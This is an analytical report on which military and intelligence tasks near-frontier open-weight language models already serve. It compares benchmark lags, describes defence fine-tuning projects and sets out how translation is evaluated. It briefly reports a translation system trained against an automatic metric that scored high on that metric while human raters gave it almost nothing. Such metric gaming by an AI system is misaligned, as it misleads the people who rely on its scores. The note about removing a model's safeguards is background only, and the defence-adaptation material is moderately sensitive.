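# Military and intelligence tasks that near-frontier open-weight language models already serve

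## What open-weight models are, and when one is good enough

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Training takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with that file and enough hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

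The developer of a closed model keeps the weights file and lets customers use the model only through its own service or under its licence. If the developer puts the file on the internet, the model is open-weight. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, uses "fully open-source" only for models whose developers also release the code and the training data, which few do.

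The frontier consists of the most capable models at a given date. In late 2026, those are closed models from American companies. The best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, are near-frontier, meaning they trail by months or one model generation.

Armed forces already use language models for office and analytic work such as translating, sorting news reports, summarizing, planning supplies, drafting paperwork, and preparing the early stages of an operational plan. Some proposals for an international agreement on AI would restrict frontier training, the training of new models meant to exceed the best existing ones. One objection is that a state that signs gives up better models its forces could have used. How much it gives up depends on which military work would continue with already public weights if frontier training stopped. One can investigate this task by task.

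### What publishing the weights permits

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* lists what users gain from published weights. They can run the model on private machines without sending data to the developer. They can adapt it to a particular job, often by fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples from one field), which costs far less than the original training. They pay only for computing, and the developer cannot alter or withdraw the model they are using. Privacy probably matters most to an army, because many of its documents must stay on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks.

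US government testers have shown that the developer's consent matters little. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined a leading model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It downloaded the weights from a public model library, ran them on its own cloud servers, and sent no queries to Z.ai.

Once a model's weights are published, nobody can recall them, because other people hold copies. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a user, or switch the model off. AISI points out that publication permanently ends these options, and that users can remove whatever safeguards the developer trained into the model. AISI counts this loss of control as a danger, and for hacking tools it surely is one. But a defence ministry weighing an agreement would see it as protection, since no supplier can take back a model already on the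 ministry's own disks.

A developer can change only its next release. RedMonk, a software-industry analyst firm, described several such changes in a September 2026 analysis, which the Japanese trade press covered in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, tightened its licence between Kimi K2 and Kimi K3. Meta published its Llama models and then kept Muse Spark closed. Existing copies of Llama and Kimi K2 still work. Lawyers disagree on whether copyright covers weights at all, so it is unclear how far such licences bind anyone.

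Closed models can also refuse urgent requests that open-weight models will answer. When attackers broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the largest public library of models, it asked closed frontier models for help, but they refused because of their built-in limits. According to @IT, Hugging Face then defended itself with one of Z.ai's open-weight GLM models. Closed models seem likely to refuse military questions about weapons and targets too.

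But size limits which open-weight models a headquarters can run. RedMonk judged Kimi K3 too large to run locally in practice, and a headquarters with one rack of chips would have to use a smaller model, which would be further behind the frontier than the headline lag suggests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models that fit on consumer graphics chips matched frontier performance within a year or less.

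### How far behind they are

The newest measurement, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), uses scores from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. It counts each open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. This lag grows by a day every day until the next open release, even though the existing model gets no worse. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

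Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that open models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026, compared with three months from 2023 to October 2025. The four-month figure depends on a generous rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and recalculates it many times on resampled results. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in as few as 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model's own score has to be higher, the lag is six months. A rough cross-check gives about seven months, because the average gap on the index was 8 points and Epoch AI puts the frontier's recent pace at 14 points a year.

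The true gap is probably wider than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with secret questions, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to published tests, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their best models. CAISI's estimates are also higher. It placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. It also found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025.

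This evidence doesn't support an estimate of the lag much narrower than three to eight months, and the lag may grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* estimates that Chinese models could slip to nine months behind. It cites tighter American rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and better defences against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

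Months are also an awkward unit for the question about an agreement. If frontier training stopped, it would matter how much worse the public models are than the best closed ones, regardless of how long ago a closed model was at their level. The lag in months and the gap in capability don't always move together. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) noted in June that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an Artificial Analysis index, which a closed model had done 3.4 months earlier, while the best closed model in June scored 60. Tom's Hardware reports a wider gap on a later edition of that index, with Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Part of the increase comes from new tests in the index on which Chinese models do worse, including one for how often a model states falsehoods as fact, a weakness that matters a good deal in intelligence work.

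### Why one average hides the tasks

An index averages results from several tests, and a model can match other models on one test and be far behind on another. CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2 and two closed models from the same season show how much the gap between models can vary from test to test.

| Test (scores in per cent) | GLM-5.2, open | Claude Opus 4.8, closed | GPT-5.5, closed |
|---|---|---|---|
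| Competition mathematics for schools (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| Repairing reported faults in public software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| Rewriting software tools in another programming language (PortBench, unpublished) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| Building attacks on a web browser's code engine (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 |

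There is no visible lag in mathematics, though this may only be because the test's questions are too easy to show one. On PortBench, an unpublished benchmark that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored little more than half as high as GPT-5.5. It probably does worse here partly because the questions are secret and partly because the tasks are long.

Testers have measured the lag most closely in hacking. AISI found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short, separate exercises and nearly seven months behind on a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers the longer figure weaker evidence because it comes from few exercises, and says that neither figure supports conclusions about other capabilities. Barry found the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

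Kimi K3 is the clearest case of a short overall lag hiding a large gap on specific tasks. By Raschka's count, it was 95 days behind overall when it came out. But in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it achieved the most serious kind of browser break-in in none of 41 attempts, while the strongest closed models averaged 20 of 41. In the simulated network attack, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

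These measurements don't separate out translation, summarizing or the work of a planning staff. The overall lag is therefore a starting assumption for those tasks, and each needs its own evidence.

### The sufficiency threshold

An open-weight model's lag behind the frontier matters for a task only if a better model would add value. For most tasks, value rises with model quality and then flattens. The sufficiency threshold is the quality above which a better model adds little military value. If V(q) is the value a task yields with a model of quality q, a force that has only public weights loses V(frontier) − V(open) when a better model exists. If the open model is past the threshold, that difference is close to zero, whether the lag is three months or twelve. The same subtraction, with models that nobody has yet trained in place of the frontier model, gives the military value lost by forgoing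 frontier training.

Beyond a modest level of capability, a better model adds little when summarizing a news article. If a wire report describes a bridge collapse, the analyst needs the place, the time, the number of dead and perhaps the suspected cause, all of which are in the text. Once a model extracts these reliably, a more capable one can only improve the wording.

An order might tell a battalion to hold a river crossing until noon without giving a reason. A good staff officer infers that another unit will probably cross there, so the battalion should not blow up the bridge, it must keep its own vehicles off the approach roads, and somebody should ask what happens if the other unit is late. These inferences draw on knowledge of how armies work and of the rest of the plan, not just the order itself. There is no obvious limit to how much a better reader could infer, so performance on this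 kind of task may still be improving at the frontier.

Longer tasks also raise the threshold. On a single step, a model that is right 95 per cent of the time looks nearly as good as one that is right 99 per cent of the time. But if a task has 30 steps that must all succeed, and errors are independent, the first model completes it 21 per cent of the time and the second 74 per cent. The threshold is lower when errors are easy to spot. A clerk who can see at a glance that a form is wrong can use a model that makes mistakes fairly often.

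Some evidence suggests that thresholds are real and that open-weight models have recently crossed one. RedMonk argues, in @IT's account, that a model matters when it is good enough for practical use, and it takes the Claude and ChatGPT models of November 2025 as the marker for that level. By its reckoning, open-weight models reached that level between April and July 2026. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, a newsletter for the chip and AI industries, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that drew wide attention in January 2025, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. By Raschka's figures, R1 was 130 days behind at launch and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind. The lag had shrunk by only five weeks, but open-weight models had apparently become capable enough to be useful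 for those jobs. Both assessments are analysts' opinions about commercial software work, so they support the idea of a threshold much better than they support any claim about work in a military headquarters.

This idea applies only when a model's usefulness for a task depends on how good the model is, regardless of what the enemy has. Hacking doesn't meet that condition, because last year's model finds nothing once defenders have fixed every flaw it can detect. Most desk work does. For example, a translation of a captured manual is just as useful to its reader whatever software the enemy runs.

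### What each kind of evidence can show

The best evidence of whether an open-weight model is good enough for a task is a controlled test in which several models, or people with and without a model, work from the same material, and a grader scores the outputs without knowing how each was produced. Only this kind of test measures quality directly. It can still mislead if the questions leaked into the training data or if the exercise is easier than the real job. For example, the simulated network in the Kimi K3 test had no defenders.

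Users' reports come next. A translator who has used a model for six months knows things that no test covers, such as which errors a tired reader misses. But users seldom have anything to compare the model with, they tend to remember the striking cases, and officers who promoted a tool have reasons to praise it.

Usage counts are weaker evidence than that, because they reflect convenience. RedMonk cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. Quality alone cannot explain that rise. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes Chinese models' success largely to price, and Luong found Kimi K2.5 selling for a quarter of the price of GPT-5.2 at the same score on the Artificial Analysis index.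 AISI found that on hacking exercises both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per exercise and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost 28 cents. When both models are good enough for a task, a buyer has little besides price to choose by, but a buyer may also choose the cheaper model when it is worse.

A purchase tender, in which an armed force invites companies to bid, shows that somebody wanted a system, described it and found money for it. Because the tender comes before there is anything to try, it can't show whether the system later worked.

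Developers' own claims are the weakest evidence, even though they are about quality, because developers choose the tests. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI's unpublished software test put it significantly below Opus 4.6, an older model. When CAISI reran two of Z.ai's published tests, in science and mathematics, it got the same scores. CAISI is part of a rival government and has its own reasons to look for a gap, but it describes its methods in enough detail that others can repeat most of the work using the same public weights.

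## How a military adapts a public model

A public language model has learned mostly from general internet text, so it may misinterpret common military abbreviations, and its training data doesn't include a unit's own orders. An armed force can fix some of this itself. It chooses a model, installs it on a closed network, connects it to a store of documents, trains it further if the answers still aren't good enough, and tests the result. A unit should probably skip the further training if a good answer depends only on finding the right paragraph of a manual.

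### Choosing a model and installing it

A military's choice of model depends largely on the computers it has. Only small models fit on laptops and desktop graphics cards, but they run fast enough there. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025), a paper from a company that sells language models for military use, reports speeds for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI. The model generated 262 tokens a second on a desktop graphics card, 95 on an expensive laptop and 23 on a light one. A token is about three quarters of an English word, so even the light laptop produced about 17 words a second, faster than people read. For comparison, GPT-5, OpenAI's closed flagship model of August 2025, ran at 155 tokens a second on the company's online service.

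The US Army was running a public model on classified networks before ChatGPT was released. In October 2022, its Research and Analysis Center (TRAC) was supporting Project Convergence, a large experiment with new equipment. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (Ruiz and Sell, 2024) describes how TRAC's analysts used T0, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to summarize documents, sort them by topic and judge their tone. T0 handled many of the documents adequately but did poorly with Army jargon and technical descriptions of equipment. The analysts could not use a commercial service on those networks. CamoGPT, the Army's later office assistant, meets the same need for a tool that the Army controls.

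Local hosting also protects against losing access to a remote model. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that in a war the enemy may destroy the data centre or cut the connection to it. They also argue that local hosting saves money. At GPT-5's prices, a user who asks 25 ordinary questions each working day costs $249 a year, one who assigns 25 long multi-step tasks a day costs $6,273, and a program that checks a data feed every minute costs $14,454. They count a local model as free after the machine is bought, which leaves out electricity and the staff who run it.

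A model on a closed network stays as it was when installed, so its information goes out of date. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, why Secretary Hegseth objected to demanding a "blemish-free record" from officers. The model disputed the premise, named Lloyd Austin as the relevant secretary, and then discussed leadership in general. Its command of language was fine, but its training text was too old.

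### Connecting documents

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model missing or updated facts without changing its weights. Software splits the documents into passages. When a user asks a question, the software finds passages that share words with the question or resemble it in meaning, and gives them to the model with the question. The model can use a new order as soon as a clerk loads it. The user can also check the answer against the source passages, which EdgeRunner's software links to for this purpose.

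The method fails when the search returns the wrong passage, or last year's version of the right one, because the model will usually write a fluent answer from whatever it gets. The passages must also fit within the amount of text the model can take in at once. For TRAC's best model, that was 4,096 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, and Ruiz and Sell saw it invent more as a text approached that limit. Newer models accept far longer texts, so this problem has shrunk.

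Park and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval by giving Qwen3-8B the three most relevant passages for each question in a test of defence knowledge. Its average score on questions with written answers rose from 55.2 to 60.4 out of 100, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 77.3 to 80.9 per cent. Each answer took 3.9 seconds instead of 0.4.

This probably understates the benefit by a good deal. Before the test, the researchers removed from the document store every passage used to write a question. That made the comparison with a retrained model fair, since that model hadn't seen those passages either. But a headquarters would keep those passages in its store, because it connects the manual so the model can find answers there.

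### Training the model further

If retrieval isn't enough, a force can change the model's weights. Continual pretraining trains the model further on raw text from the field, such as manuals and regulations, so that it learns the vocabulary. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs then teaches it to use that vocabulary when answering questions. Finally, preference training compares a better and a worse answer to the same question and shifts the weights towards the better one.

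No army has hundreds of thousands of questions and answers ready for training, so developers have another language model write them from doctrine. *O_FT@EvalLLM2025* (Rousseau, Perroux and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team from the telecoms company Orange and the newspaper Ouest-France entered a contest to adapt models to defence, using documents from the French defence ministry's AI agency. The team used GPT-4.1-mini, a closed OpenAI model, to write about 90,000 examples from those documents, then trained Mistral 7B, a French open-weight model, on them. An army with secret documents would need to write the examples with an open-weight model, such as Mixtral, which TRAC used, or Qwen3-30B, which Park and colleagues used.

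Training a model only on specialist material can damage skills it already had. Developers can reduce the damage simply by mixing in general examples, but they have to know to do so. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned a model on defence questions alone, it averaged 56.0 on general tests of knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. When they added general examples, it averaged 61.7 and also did better on the defence questions.

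Wrong training settings do worse damage. FitzGerald and colleagues made more than 40 full training runs. In the worst run they report, the weights changed ten times as fast per step as in the final version, the batches of examples were smaller, and the model made about six times as many errors on infantry questions. Mundane bugs also waste time. The first French models never produced the end-of-text marker and went on writing indefinitely, because a software library had failed to add it to the training documents. TRAC's last model sometimes wrote that OpenAI had created it, which it had learned from a public set of training examples.

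Rousseau and colleagues report that their adapted models did better than before on defence knowledge and about as well on general tasks. They acknowledge that their own tests are weakened because they divided the material by passage, so pages from the same document could end up in both the training set and the test set.

### TRACLM and the pull of a newer base model

TRAC built the TRACLM series of models after its experience with T0. All three versions started from models that are now obsolete, but the series shows better than later projects how much an adapted model depends on the public model it is built from.

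The training text came from about 4,300 unclassified Army publications, totaling more than 80 million tokens. For the first version, TRAC trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the text with almost no cleaning. It could continue a text but couldn't reliably follow an instruction. For the second, TRAC took a larger base model, removed tables of contents and reference lists from the text, and added 52,000 general question-and-answer examples. That version answered well but handled follow-up questions poorly. For the third, TRAC used Mixtral to turn the publications into roughly 500,000 question-and-answer pairs and mixed these with 300,000 general ones.

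To compare the versions, TRAC wrote MilBench, a set of multiple-choice tests. Four of its five Army tasks have 10,000 items each. In one, the model picks a missing word. In the other three, it decides whether one sentence follows another, whether a sentence paraphrases a paragraph, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The fifth task has 577 exam questions from the US Military Academy and the Army's staff college. The averages below also include two public tests of general knowledge and truthfulness.

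| Model | Base model | Army training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACLM-v1 | RedPajama, 3 billion parameters | Raw publications | 36.1 |
| TRACLM-v2 | Llama 2, 7 billion | Cleaned publications | 52.2 |
| TRACLM-v3 | Mistral, 7 billion | Question-and-answer pairs | 69.2 |
| Mistral's own chat version | Mistral, 7 billion | None | 62.7 |
| Meta's own chat version | Llama 3, 8 billion | None | 63.1 |

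The third version beat the second by 17 points. Mistral's own chat version, which had no Army training, beat the second by 10.5. So perhaps 10 of the 17 points came from switching to a newer public model, and the other 6 or 7 from TRAC's work. Ruiz and Sell changed the base model and the training method together each time, so nobody can separate the two effects exactly.

Army training gave TRACLM-v3 no visible advantage on the exam questions, the task an officer would find most familiar, over the slightly newer Llama 3. Llama 3 answered 72.9 per cent correctly and TRACLM-v3 answered 69.9 per cent, a difference of 17 questions that could be due to chance. TRACLM-v3 had higher averages mostly because it was better at deciding whether one sentence follows another, where it scored 85.6 and Llama 3 scored 59.5.

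MilBench was a rough test. The first TRACLM, which couldn't follow instructions, scored higher on paraphrases than the third, a result Ruiz and Sell call anomalous and don't explain. Some of the exam questions refer to a map or text that the test no longer includes, and the staff-college questions are outdated and come from online study guides. More importantly, a model that recognises a paraphrase of a logistics manual may still plan a convoy badly.

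### EdgeRunner's claim to match GPT-5

EdgeRunner 20B is a language model trained on military material and small enough to run on a laptop. Its makers say it matches GPT-5 on military tasks. If that were right, the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones would hardly matter for those tasks.

FitzGerald and colleagues generated 1.6 million training records from military documents and websites. One language model summarized each document, another wrote questions and answers from each passage, and a third accepted, repaired or discarded the results. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on these records, then tested it and GPT-5 on the same set of questions. A judge model compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, partly correct or incorrect.

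Both models have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how long they work on a problem before answering. The table gives EdgeRunner's errors relative to GPT-5's at the same setting, recalculated from the published figures. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Test set (number of questions) | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms, mostly infantry (180) | 5% fewer | 27% fewer | 35% fewer* |
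| Combat medicine (446) | 8% fewer | 32% more | 69% more* |
| Cyber operations (142) | 24% more | 39% more | 9% fewer |
| General military knowledge (5,000) | 5% more* | 5% fewer* | 5% fewer* |

EdgeRunner wins three of the twelve comparisons, GPT-5 wins two, and the company counts the other seven as ties because their p-values were above 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two models were equally good. With few questions, large differences often arise by chance, so a high p-value may just mean that the test was too small to detect a real difference.

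On the cyber questions, EdgeRunner made 39 per cent more errors than GPT-5 at medium effort, the setting the company recommends, but the result still counted as a tie (p = 0.42). Judging from the p-value, EdgeRunner would have had to make nearly twice as many errors as GPT-5 for the result to count as a loss. In combat medicine it made 32 per cent more errors, also a tie (p = 0.08), but at high effort the gap widened and EdgeRunner clearly lost.

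To establish parity, a tester has to say in advance how large a difference would matter, perhaps 10 per cent more errors, and then show that the data rule out anything larger. Only the set of 5,000 general questions is big enough for this. EdgeRunner made 5 per cent fewer errors on that set at medium effort (p = 0.003) and 5 per cent more at low effort, so "parity" is a fair description there. The absolute difference is unclear because the company withholds the scores. If GPT-5 got 30 per cent of the questions wrong at medium effort, EdgeRunner got about 28.5 per cent wrong.

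Even that result comes from a test that favored EdgeRunner. The system that generated the training data also generated the general, infantry and medical test questions, using different prompts. Three Army officers checked the questions, and the company removed those that closely matched training records. But the remaining questions still resemble the training questions in subject, phrasing and the kind of answer required. One infantry question asks how artillery units provide counterfire when the enemy is jamming signals. The reference answer lists preplanned fire missions, manual gunnery solutions, redundant communications and passive sensors. A good officer might reasonably give a different list, while a model trained on thousands of similar question-and-answer pairs is more likely to match the reference answer.

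The cyber set is the exception, because a former Army specialist wrote all of it from scratch without AI. EdgeRunner made more errors on it than GPT-5 at low and medium effort and slightly fewer at high effort, but 142 questions are too few to show which model is more accurate.

Neither model could consult documents during the test, and only gpt-oss-20b had been trained specifically on the subject matter. A military choosing between them would give either model access to its manuals, and GPT-5 might gain more from that because it had more to learn. FitzGerald and colleagues also don't report how gpt-oss-20b did on these questions before the training, so it is unclear how much of its result came from the 1.6 million training records.

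Outsiders can't easily check any of this because the company keeps the questions secret on national security grounds, though it invites US service members and defence civil servants to request an audit. The company also has a product to sell, so the result would be more credible if someone without a stake in it had repeated it on new questions.

The most important limit is that the questions test only whether a model can recall and explain doctrine. A staff officer has to apply doctrine to a particular river, enemy and fuel shortage, and then defend the result to a commander. EdgeRunner's results suggest that a small open-weight model can serve as a reference for US doctrine about as well as GPT-5 can from memory, but they provide almost no evidence about its ability to plan.

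### What SALUTE's training added

SALUTE, the newest of these projects, shows the effect of each stage more clearly because it reports scores before and after each one. Researchers at two South Korean universities and the defence company Hanwha Systems adapted Alibaba's Qwen3-8B to American doctrine. Hanwha paid for 96 per cent of the work.

The pretraining data came from 8,119 public documents from the US armed services and the Pentagon. Removing duplicates and the worst 15 per cent of passages by a quality score left about 107 million tokens for continual pretraining. Dropping 30 per cent gave a worse model than dropping nothing. For fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B wrote 255,000 question-and-answer pairs from doctrine and ten years of defence news. Preference training used about 19,000 pairs of better and worse answers, together with 273,000 general ones.

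The test has 2,638 questions with written answers and 973 multiple-choice questions, all from passages that the researchers kept out of the training data. A judge model scores the written answers for correctness, completeness, relevance and overall quality.

| Model | Written answers, average | Written answers, correctness only | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base, the starting point | 56.0 | 55.4 | 72.0 |
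| Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's chat version | 55.2 | 54.7 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3-8B with retrieval | 60.4 | 58.6 | 80.9 |
| Salute-LLM, the adapted model | 64.5 | 60.9 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.8 | 61.8 | 78.1 |
| GPT-5 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 92.2 |

The adapted model, Salute-LLM, scored 8.5 points higher than its base model on written answers and 14 points higher on multiple choice. These gains closed about half the gap to GPT-5 on written answers and about two thirds on multiple choice. Salute-LLM also beat the much larger Qwen3-30B on both.

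Correctness rose by only 5.6 points, which closed about a third of the gap to GPT-5 and left the model slightly behind Qwen3-30B. Completeness rose by 12 points, so a good part of the improvement consists of fuller answers that look more like the reference answers. An officer benefits from that, but would care more about whether an answer is true.

Park and colleagues also trained versions with stages left out. With fine-tuning and preference training but no continual pretraining, the model scored 63.5 on written answers and 84.6 on multiple choice. Adding continual pretraining on 107 million tokens of doctrine before those stages raised each score by only about a point. Used alone, continual pretraining added 4.7 points on written answers and 6.5 on multiple choice, so the stages seem to teach much the same things.

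The test has biases in both directions. The same model wrote the training pairs and the test questions by the same method, which favours the fine-tuned model, Salute-LLM, as in the EdgeRunner test. In the other direction, GPT-5 removed questions it judged faulty, which may have included some it would have got wrong. Two people with defence experience graded three models' answers to 100 of the questions. They put Salute-LLM at 62.8, Qwen3-30B at 59.5 and Qwen3-8B at 55.4, the same order as the judge model's. Five practitioners from a defence company audited 400 questions and accepted them all, but under a lenient rule that passed a question if each reviewer found at most one fault in it, even a factual error.

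Salute-LLM beat a retrieval-equipped Qwen3-8B by 4 points on written answers and 5 on multiple choice. If the relevant passages were put back in the document store, Qwen3-8B might well score higher. A headquarters would most likely want the adapted model with retrieval, but Park and colleagues don't report a score for that combination. They release their models for research only and say they don't intend them for real operations.

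### What adaptation costs in computing

A common rule puts the computing needed for training at six operations per parameter per token. Two of them run the text through the model, and the other four work out how each parameter should change. Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion parameters. SALUTE's continual pretraining covered 107 million tokens of doctrine and 10 million of general web text, once:

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (117 × 10^6) ≈ 5.6 × 10^18 FLOP

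Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, a 2025 frontier model. That is roughly 90 million times as much.

The same rule gives similar figures for the other projects. The French team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 60 million tokens in three passes, which took about 7.6 × 10^18 FLOP. TRAC trained its second version on about 82 million tokens in five passes, which took about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP.

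Continual pretraining used the least computing of SALUTE's training stages, about 4 chip-hours on a high-end Nvidia chip out of about 166 for all stages. If the chips computed at the same rate throughout, the whole training took around 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP, about two million times less than Grok 4. At a rental price of $5 per chip-hour, it would cost $830. That figure excludes trial runs, the computing that Qwen3-30B used to write the examples, and salaries, which surely cost more than everything else together.

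So a university group or a small army office can adapt a public model. Researchers linked to the PLA, for example, turned one of Meta's Llama models into ChatBIT, a tool for open-source intelligence. If an agreement on frontier training still let states adapt existing weights, almost all of them could afford the computing to do it.

Adaptation takes little compute only because somebody else has already trained and published the base model. Ruiz and Sell note that training even a model of 3 to 7 billion parameters from scratch takes trillions of tokens. By the same rule, training an 8-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens would take 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about 8,500 times as much as SALUTE's continual pretraining. TRAC got much of its improvement by waiting for a new base model to be published and starting again from it. Under an agreement that halted new base models, it would have had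 to keep using the old one.

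## Translation

TRACLM, EdgeRunner and Salute-LLM all work in English. Armies also deal with people who speak and write other languages, and how good a translation must be depends on its purpose.

An intelligence unit often collects more foreign text than its linguists can read. A rough machine translation lets an analyst decide which items to send to a linguist. The translation can be clumsy as long as it conveys the subject, names, places and dates. Omissions do the most harm, because an analyst is unlikely to return to a message that seemed unimportant in translation.

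A translation for a report has to be much better, since its readers will act on the wording without seeing the original. If the model drops the "not" from "the battalion will not cross before dawn", the English still reads well but means the opposite. A careful unit therefore has a linguist correct the draft. The model is good enough once correcting its draft takes less time than translating from scratch.

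Soldiers talking with allied troops can ask again when a sentence makes no sense, so they care more about speed and offline use than about perfect accuracy. Intercepted phone calls and radio traffic are harder to translate because software usually transcribes the audio before a model translates it, and any mistake in the transcript carries over into the translation.

### How testers score translations

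The main public contest is WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, which sets new texts every year. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 round. The organisers collected news articles, social media posts, stories and short video clips, and used a program to pick the articles, posts and clips that looked hardest to translate. For most languages, bilingual annotators marked each error in a passage as minor or major, then scored the passage from 0 to 100, a method WMT calls Error Span Annotation. For two language pairs, the annotators also named the type of each error, and a formula turned the errors into a negative score.

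Annotators are expensive, so developers mostly rely on learned metrics. The best known, COMET, is a neural network trained on past human scores. It predicts the score a person would give a translation, using the original text, the translation and a human translation of the same text. Some versions work without the human translation.

COMET is poor at ranking good translations of the same passage. Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, took 398 English passages from the 2025 round, drew eight Chinese or Russian translations of each, and compared the metrics' rankings with the annotators'. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 100 means the same order, the best COMET version scored 5 for Chinese and 9 for Russian, while GPT-5.4, as a judge model, scored about 21 and 31. The best judge models picked the annotators' favourite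 only 22 per cent of the time in Chinese and 37 per cent in Russian, against 12.5 per cent by chance.

Metrics do better at ranking whole systems, because errors on single passages average out. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, gives figures from the 2026 round. An older COMET version scored 0.86 and the best judge model scored 0.92, where 1 means full agreement with human raters about which system is better.

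Developers can train a translation system to score well on automatic metrics. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, warned that automatic scores might favour systems that use such metrics to choose among their own drafts. Tencent trained its 2025 entry, Shy-hunyuan-MT, with a COMET-type metric and a judge model. It ranked first for Egyptian Arabic on automatic scores, but human annotators gave it 3.2 out of 100. It had probably written formal Modern Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic, a common failure that year that metrics can easily fail to detect.

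Human scores are noisy too. When Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations, their scores for a single translation typically spread about 16 points around the average. A gap of two or three points between systems can be statistically significant across a whole test but too small for any one reader to notice.

### Widely used languages

The table gives human scores from the 2025 round. Shy-hunyuan-MT competed in the category for open-weight models of at most 20 billion parameters. Each language had different annotators, so scores are comparable only within a row. A dash means annotators did not score that system.

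| Language pair | Gemini 2.5 Pro, closed | GPT-4.1, closed | Shy-hunyuan-MT, open | DeepSeek-V3, open | Human translator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Czech to Ukrainian | 92.9 | 92.1 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| English to Ukrainian | 90.3 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| English to Chinese | 83.8 | 84.0 | 88.2 | 85.0 | 82.1 |
| English to Russian | 83.4 | 76.2 | 80.2 | 73.6 | 70.5 |
| English to Japanese | 85.8 | 83.7 | 79.9 | 79.3 | 89.2 |
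| English to Estonian | 78.8 | 72.2 | 70.3 | – | 83.1 |
| English to Icelandic | 77.6 | 68.0 | 63.2 | – | 87.5 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 94.9 | 82.8 | 1.7 | 77.3 | 92.6 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 77.0 | 3.2 | 56.8 | 78.5 |
| English to Maasai | 9.8 | – | 4.8 | 3.0 | 9.6 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall, but it had little or no lead over the small open model, Shy-hunyuan-MT, in the languages that matter most to large armies. Gemini scored two points higher into Ukrainian and three points higher into Russian, but four points lower into Chinese. Into Korean, one of the pairs with negative scores, Shy-hunyuan-MT scored −2.5, Gemini −2.7 and the human translator −1.9, a statistical tie. Shy-hunyuan-MT also scored at least as high as the human translators into Ukrainian, Russian and Chinese. Those human translations are a weaker standard than they may seem, because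 they had not gone through the extra rounds of correction that high-stakes work gets.

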